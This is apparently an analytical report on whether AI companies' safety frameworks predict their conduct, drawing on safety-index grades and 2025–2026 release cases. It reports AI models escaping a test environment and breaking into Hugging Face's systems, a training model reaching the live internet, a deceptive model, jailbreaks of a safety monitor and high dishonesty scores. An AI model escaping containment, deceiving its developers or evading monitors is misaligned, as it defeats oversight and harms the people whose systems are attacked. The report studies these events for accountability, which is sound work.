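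The table also includes the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which covered eight of the nine companies.

| Company | Frameworks, winter 2025 | Risk assessment, winter 2025 | Frameworks, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
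| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D+ | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral AI | not graded | not graded | F | F |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Calculating it for summer 2026 means ranking the companies from 1 to 9 on each grade and giving companies with the same grade the average of the places they share.

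On frameworks, Anthropic to xAI take ranks 1 to 5 in the order of the table, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud share 6.5, and DeepSeek and Mistral AI share 8.5. On risk assessment, the top three share rank 2, Meta is 4, xAI is 5 and the last four share 7.5. The average rank is 5 in both lists. Next, take each company's distance from 5 in both lists and multiply the two. Anthropic, for example, is 4 places above average on frameworks and 3 on risk assessment, which gives 12. The nine products add up to 53. The squared distances add up to 59 for frameworks and 53 for risk assessment, so the correlation is

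53 / √(59 × 53) ≈ 0.95

Chance would rarely produce such a close match, even with only nine companies. It is still weak evidence that frameworks predict practice.

The same panel gave both sets of grades at the same time, so a reviewer with a good opinion of a company may be generous to it in both domains. Not every reviewer graded every domain, but outsiders can't tell how much the two groups overlapped because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The framework grades also partly reflect what companies do, because reviewers raised those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly for having dedicated safety teams. The risk assessment grades depend on what companies disclose, which the Institute can't verify and assumes is true.

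The correlation also provides little evidence about the quality of the frameworks, because nearly all of it comes from the gap between the five companies that have published one and the four that have not. Replacing the framework grades with a yes or no for "has published a framework" still gives a correlation of 0.92 with the risk assessment ranks. Among the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, framework grades range from B- to C, but all three have a C+ for risk assessment. Someone choosing between them would learn almost nothing about their testing from the framework grades.

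### Do earlier grades predict later ones?

A better test of prediction compares framework grades from winter 2025 with later risk assessment grades, from summer 2026. For the eight companies in both editions, the correlation is 0.97, compared with 0.74 between the winter and summer risk assessment grades. A company's framework seems to have predicted its later testing better than its earlier testing did.

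Much of this difference comes from one company. In winter, Z.ai had a D- for its framework and a D+ for risk assessment, the fourth-best grade, and it then fell to an F. Without Z.ai, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.88. The rest of the difference arises because four companies had the same D for risk assessment in winter, so that grade could not rank them, whereas their framework grades could. The two editions are only about half a year apart, which gave the leading companies little time to lose their lead. All but one of the summer reviewers had already served on the panel, so they had little reason to change their minds.

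Among the five companies whose framework grades changed between the editions, there was no pattern linking those changes to changes in risk assessment grades. Meta improved on both and xAI declined on both. Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud improved on frameworks but declined on risk assessment, while Google DeepMind declined on frameworks and its risk assessment grade did not change. If better frameworks do lead to better testing, half a year may be too short for the effect to appear. Six of the eight companies also got lower risk assessment grades than before, which may mean that the reviewers had become stricter rather than that the companies were testing less.

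The grades are therefore some evidence that companies with frameworks test more than companies without them. An investor could use this to rule out the weakest companies, but the grades don't show that frameworks made any company test more.

### High rank, low standard

A rank correlation compares companies with one another, not with what they promised, so a company can rank first for both its framework and its practice and still break its promises. Cumming (2025) announced the winter index under the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, even though companies with higher grades for their frameworks also tended to have higher grades for practice.

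The best grade any of the nine companies received for risk assessment in summer 2026 was a C+. None had run a trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own internal use of a model. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so outside testers could not have warned it in time about the risks of that use.

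The Future of Life Institute goes further and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on a contrast between reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It did not check whether each company had followed its framework, so its evidence does not directly show whether frameworks predict conduct.

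The index comes closest to such a check on whistleblowing, where reviewers compared companies' written policies with their treatment of employees who raised concerns. They found that the record did not match the policy at several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but it would have misled anyone trying to predict how the company would treat a critic, because Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising it publicly. Some of the other cases are allegations that the companies may dispute.

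## What happened when a commitment stood in the way of a release?

Most of the promises in the scorecards are easy to keep. A few have been tested when a company had a model ready and a commercial reason to release it. For each case, the useful facts are what the company had written, how the model performed, what the company did and how it answered its critics. Many of the accusations against companies come from the Midas Project, a campaign group, so its reading of a framework is one side of a dispute.

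### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's framework consists mostly of things the company "may" do, but it also sets some numerical limits. One of them concerns lying. xAI would deploy a system only if it had a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. The criterion appears in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a hostile review of the framework, which xAI published in August 2025.

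A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. In its report on the model, xAI gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to a postscript in the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

xAI did not directly acknowledge that it had broken its rule. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), it reasoned that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at skills that can serve harmful ends, and therefore presented a low risk of misuse and loss of control. It also argued that the MASK result was no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But xAI acknowledged in the same document that the model can be used for general chat.

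In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports the Midas Project's view that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a coding agent, because it acts on its own. AI Lab Watch, by contrast, thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, with disastrous results), so a model could pass and still be dangerous. If so, xAI may have done little harm by ignoring the limit, but xAI still misled anyone who read the framework and expected it to hold back a model that scored 71.9%.

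Later models scored closer to the 50% limit. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, gives that model 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't, so whether it meets the limit depends on which mode counts. The limit may have led xAI to make its models more honest, or only to train them until they scored just under 50%.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording

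OpenAI's framework lists similar safeguards for cyber capabilities and biology. If a model is rated High in cyber capabilities, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, even if nobody is misusing it.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, in which the model solved professional hacking puzzles, exploited real flaws in web applications, and attacked an imitation computer network from start to finish. In the network test, called Cyber Range, it solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. No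 earlier model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but rated it High because it could not rule that out. The security company Irregular tested the model and, in *Model Evaluation*, reported that it was "materially similar" to its predecessors and called the rating conservative. OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating, so this part of its decision was cautious.

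The company then added safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required heavy users of risky cyber functions to verify their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these weaknesses did not justify delaying the release.

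OpenAI did much less about misalignment. It monitored its employees' use of the model, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". In the same system card, it said it had recently realised that its framework was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction.

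An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

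The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, appears in the framework's column explaining why High cyber capability is dangerous, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. That entry could apply to every High model or only to those that are also autonomous. The critics' reading seems to fit the text better, though OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it intended.

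OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cyber capability and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous. It admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy. Outside evidence was mixed. Irregular found that the model still struggled with long-range planning, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. If OpenAI had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, it would probably have required the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

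### Google's tests of an earlier model

In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also reports gold-medal performance on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad.

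Google hasn't defined "material", but more than doubling a score very likely qualifies. That gain was in solving puzzles, which isn't obviously dangerous. The chemistry results are closer to the framework's concerns. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists these as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. Solving olympiad problems is still far from making a weapon, so these results were a reason to test the upgrade again but didn't prove it was unsafe.

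When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. This answer doesn't address the promise, which depends on how much performance improves, not on whether the underlying model is new. Asked again, Google said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

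A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this model since the upgrade, which would mean that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it.

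In the passage that Gallagher quotes, Google promises to evaluate, but not to publish the evaluation. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it kept this promise, and the complaint is about disclosure. To check this, an outsider would need to know which model Google tested and the dates and results of the additional tests.

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its higher tier of safeguards, the best early example of a company acting as its framework suggested. Its policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft for a model that crossed a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic applied that protection without proof that its model had crossed the threshold, because it could not show that the risk was low.

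By applying stricter safeguards, Anthropic did what its policy required if it had to show that the model was safe, and more than it had promised if someone first had to show that the model was dangerous. Either way, a reader of the policy would have expected the safeguards at about this point, and no incident had forced the company to add them.

The main criticism is that the step may have been unnecessary, since there was still no compelling evidence of high risk months later. The promise was also easier to keep than a promise to stop, because Anthropic could meet it without holding the model back. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, so this case is evidence about routine safeguards under the old policy, not about what the company would do if it had no safeguards ready.

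### From a break-in to a "Critical" model

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Either ability would require the same halt in development as a Critical rating in biology. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

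In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and the other was more capable and unreleased. Several safety advocates argued that this met the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI did not respond to specific questions about this, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

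The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a plain reading supported the advocates, but he conceded that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. This objection applies only to the first definition. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel, and OpenAI has not precisely defined "hardened" or "novel".

The attack also weakened OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the company had argued that misalignment safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. In July, its models reportedly acted on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could fairly reply that the models were in a test, not in "large-scale internal deployment". But on that reading, the framework offers no clear protection during tests, which is when the failure happened.

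In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was not the model involved in the break-in. For models close to deployment, it had paused reinforcement-learning training (which rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. Many Astra and cyber research jobs also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

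OpenAI denied that the changes were solely a response to the Hugging Face incident. It acknowledged that the incident had shown its safety assumptions to be too weak, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The framework can explain the pause in work on Astra, because OpenAI thought that model might be Critical. A passage that required the wider pause in training is harder to find, and that pause looks more like a management decision after the break-in.

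In early September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber risk and began releasing it within days, with restricted access to its strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the safeguards it lists include restricting access to trusted users. The framework therefore called for both the designation and the restrictions.

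OpenAI had already paused the work when it applied the label, so applying it didn't stop any work. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether OpenAI raised its safeguards to meet a demanding standard or wrote a standard that its safeguards could meet. The company had expected to finish any update to the framework before a model reached the threshold, but it was still rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was already close.

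### Two more stops in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

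The thresholds in OpenAI's framework are based on a model's capabilities, not on whether it has escaped. The most relevant passage covers evidence that safeguards "are not working as expected", and it requires OpenAI only to check the information and review the safeguards. That review might have taken an afternoon, with training still running. Management chose a much more expensive response because of an incident.

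A week after the escape, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, which relays reports from larger outlets. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

The framework offers some basis for this decision. If a highly capable model tends to deceive people or undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work. But OpenAI could try to show this by monitoring the model more closely, and the framework sets no minimum alignment test score for release. A reader of the framework could have predicted extra scrutiny, but not that OpenAI would cancel the release.

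This is still the strongest evidence that OpenAI will give up a flagship release for safety reasons, and it counts against critics' view that commercial pressure always wins. It is weaker evidence for the framework, because OpenAI could have released the model without clearly breaking a written rule.

### What insiders add

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he was well placed to compare the framework with what the company did. The description of his roles comes from his essay in *The Atlantic*, as excerpted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

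Robinson's main criticism is that OpenAI's culture is broken. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had worked on the safety of aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system. He also criticised "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, finds problems and strengthens the safeguards. He thinks this guarantees periodic failures that get worse as models become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

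The events of 2026 fit this description fairly well. OpenAI tightened its controls after the break-in in July and again after the escape in September. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", which makes it harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's complaint. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company had just done both, so it and Robinson may disagree mainly about whether reacting to failures is good enough.

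His testimony is limited as evidence about the framework because his charge concerned OpenAI's culture rather than a specific rule it broke. He also left with a case to make and, as he acknowledged, a public relations firm to help him make it. But he had led the drafting of the framework and was in charge of its safety reports when OpenAI explained what it had meant by the disputed passage on autonomy, so the explanation may well reflect what the drafters intended, though outsiders had only the text.

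Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, confirms that the company's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" but does not believe it led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Robinson worries about companies that follow rules without caring about their purpose. Karnofsky's account gives a reason why even people who do care might interpret the evidence in the company's favour.

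Outsiders may not get much more testimony backed by documents. Within days of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with whistleblowing, but an employee who wanted to prove that a company had broken its framework would probably need to disclose such information.

In its own account in November, OpenAI said a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. OpenAI also requires "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. When OpenAI ran the new monitoring system on records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm at a point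 about half an hour after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The changes bring OpenAI closer to what critics said its framework already required for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The company seems to have adopted much of the disputed safeguard after an incident rather than because of the framework's text.

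The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI built the system after studying that attack. The September escape is better evidence because the system quickly caught a new failure, though it did not prevent it. OpenAI reports all of these results itself. It also says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so an outsider can't assume the group reviews every one.

### How much the texts would have forecast

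The table compares what each company did with what a careful reader of its framework would have expected. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it covers only the disputed safeguards, because OpenAI did apply safeguards against misuse.

| Case | What the text suggested | What the company did | Required, or management's choice? | Would the text have forecast it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's higher safeguards, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards near the threshold | Applied them without proof of danger | Required, or slightly stricter | Yes |
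| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release at 50% dishonesty or more | Released it at 71.9% | Management set the limit aside | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for internal use | Released it without them | Management relied on its intended meaning | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations of the upgrade | Cited old tests, then said it had run more | Required, but outsiders can't confirm it | Unclear |
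| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | A halt for a Critical model | Paused work on Astra and other training | Partly required, partly a response to an incident | Partly |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A Critical rating and stronger safeguards | Rated it Critical and restricted access | Required | Yes |
| OpenAI's 11-day halt, September 2026 | A review of the failed safeguards | Stopped training its most capable models | Management's choice after an incident | No |
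| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Closer scrutiny of a deceptive model | Cancelled the planned release | Management's choice after tests | No |

A reader relying only on the frameworks' text would have correctly predicted two of the eight outcomes (25%), or four (50%) if the unclear and partial cases count as successes. In the two earlier of the four misses, xAI and OpenAI did less than they had written. In the two from September 2026, OpenAI did more than it had written, so a reader who assumed that companies fall short of their frameworks would also have got those wrong.

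The share does not measure how often frameworks predict conduct, because these cases were chosen for their prominence. Five of the eight involve OpenAI, and four of those happened within two months of each other. Releases in which a company ran the promised tests, found nothing alarming and shipped the model rarely make the news, and including them would probably raise the share.

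## How often do companies rewrite their commitments?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. Checking a company's conduct only against the version in force at the time can therefore be misleading, because a company that removes a rule and then does what the rule prohibited complies with the current version but breaks its original promise.

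### Complying with the text and keeping the promise

To forecast what a company will do in two years, a reader needs to know how often the company follows its framework and how likely the relevant commitment is to survive until then. Suppose that each revision has a 90% chance of leaving a commitment intact. The chance that it survives eight revisions is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Suppose also that the company keeps 95% of the commitments that are in force, and that after removing a commitment it still does what it had promised 30% of the time. The chance that it does what it first promised is then

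0.43 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.30 ≈ 0.58

In a hypothetical example, an auditor who checked only the current text would find 95% compliance. Companies don't revise commitments at random, because they have most reason to reconsider a commitment when it is about to become expensive. The commitments that matter most to readers may therefore be the least likely to survive.

Anthropic's first policy revision shows how a company can restore compliance by changing the rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it did not follow the policy exactly. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to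 establish the safety margin the policy called for.

Anthropic dealt with three of these lapses at least partly by rewriting the policy. It extended the interval between tests to six months, clarified the wording on autonomy, and replaced the safety margin with informal estimates. It had sensible reasons, since the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and it disclosed the lapses voluntarily. But a test after five months, which would have been two months late under the first version, now complies with the policy.

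### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests, fewer fixed methods, new reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
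| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; statement that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors |
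| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons rewritten |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold rewritten; fewer employees see unredacted risk reports |

Under Anthropic's original policy, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company scaled up its models faster than it could meet the safety requirements (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The second version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but added the exception for competitors described earlier.

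Version 2.2 took effect about a week before Anthropic activated its higher tier of safeguards in May 2025, and it made that tier's security requirements easier to meet. This complicates one of the best examples of a company following its framework. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to get round a model's refusals than to steal it. This may well be right, but a reader of version 2.1 would have expected protection against more kinds of insider than version 2.2 required.

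In version 3.0, Anthropic made separate lists of what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. Its own list contains ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments and better red-teaming. Anthropic could do everything on its own list and still fail to meet the safety standard on the industry list.

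Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and promised to grade its progress publicly. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, so this is limited evidence of the company's reliability. Still, the goal had a deadline and a test, so an outsider with the data could check it more easily than the old promise to pause.

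The third version also requires a risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic published reports in February and August 2026. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, which makes revisions easier to follow but doesn't prevent them.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive an almost unredacted version and have 30 days to comment publicly. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, which makes this commitment stronger than it was in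 February.

Anthropic has weakened other parts of the third version. It first promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, but also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version. The February threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. Since May, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, so one that greatly helped such a team without replacing a specialist might cross the old threshold but not the new one. However, the new threshold covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one required damage "far beyond" that.

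Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold twice since February. At first, the threshold was met if a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors kept overall progress constant, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may reflect honest attempts to define something hard to measure, but readers using the February and July versions could reach different conclusions about the same model.

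### Pause clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". The changes differ by company.

OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version still requires a halt for a Critical model, but it also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

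In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take additional precautions, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready. In the second version, from February 2025, it said only that its response might include such a pause. A reader could have predicted some response from either version, but the second gives less reason to expect a pause. The Future of Life Institute asks Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding" and says it is unclear which body inside the company could stop a deployment without executives' agreement.

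Meta's promise to stop already depended on competitors in its February 2025 framework, because it covers only threats that Meta's model would "uniquely enable". The Institute does not specify in its summary how Meta weakened its pledge, and it urges only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats. The evidence of a retreat is therefore strongest for Anthropic and weakest for Meta.

METR's December 2025 comparison listed all four companies as having conditions for halting development and deployment, even though OpenAI had added its provision on competitors eight months earlier. A checklist can show that a framework has a halting clause but miss an exception that makes the clause much less likely to apply.

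### The case for rewriting

Karnofsky says he pushed for Anthropic's change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. His main argument is that the old policy put Anthropic under pressure "to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher quotes him. If a company can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop, it may report more honestly.

The record from 2026 partly supports Karnofsky's account. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Any pressure to deny the capability did not stop Anthropic from taking this relatively easy precaution. The timing fits Karnofsky's account, but it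 also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic dropped its promise when it was about to become hard to keep.

By November, Anthropic had apparently declared that it had crossed its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the wording in the company's stock market filing changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met". The article is in Swedish, was written by AI, and relays another organisation's account of the filing. If this is right, Anthropic made the kind of admission that its old policy discouraged. The new policy may not be the reason, though, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks.

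Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a different reason, telling *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. In the third version of the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would lead competitors to adopt similar ones and would inform legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Competitors did publish frameworks, and some laws now require them, but Anthropic still could not count on others to pause.

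Kaplan's argument is a good one against an open-ended pause by one company, but it is weaker against a short delay. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and alignment. He called this "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic evidently thought a six-week delay was acceptable. It could have replaced its promise to pause with a promise to delay by up to a fixed number of weeks, which Kaplan's argument would not rule out.

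### The case against

The reviewers of the AI Safety Index called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But readers can confirm the change at Anthropic for themselves by comparing the old and new texts.

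Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise its policy, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees repeatedly presenting the policy as an explicit commitment and telling him to hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Karnofsky's concession. The policy's text allowed revisions, so Anthropic complied with it when it removed the promise, but people who had relied on what employees told them were misled.

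In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that AI companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In Gallagher's summary of their argument, developers depend on investors and compute suppliers who won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety comes under pressure to maximise profit. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which it had never had to act on. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

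Hermle and Leicht were right about the promise to pause, but Anthropic did not discard the rest of its policy, and it added to some parts. Investors also seem to tolerate some delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. The rise may reflect other news, or investors may have thought that six weeks would cost little, so it doesn't show that they would accept a pause without an end date.

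METR, which introduced these policies, described them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as a first step and predicted that voluntary commitments would be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". It also said that such a policy specifies the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous. Anthropic's current policy does this mainly in its recommendations for the industry. Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems fair for the roadmap but too harsh for the risk reports, because Anthropic has to publish those at stated intervals.

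### Delays that the text no longer requires

In November, besides delaying training, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It postponed some releases because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

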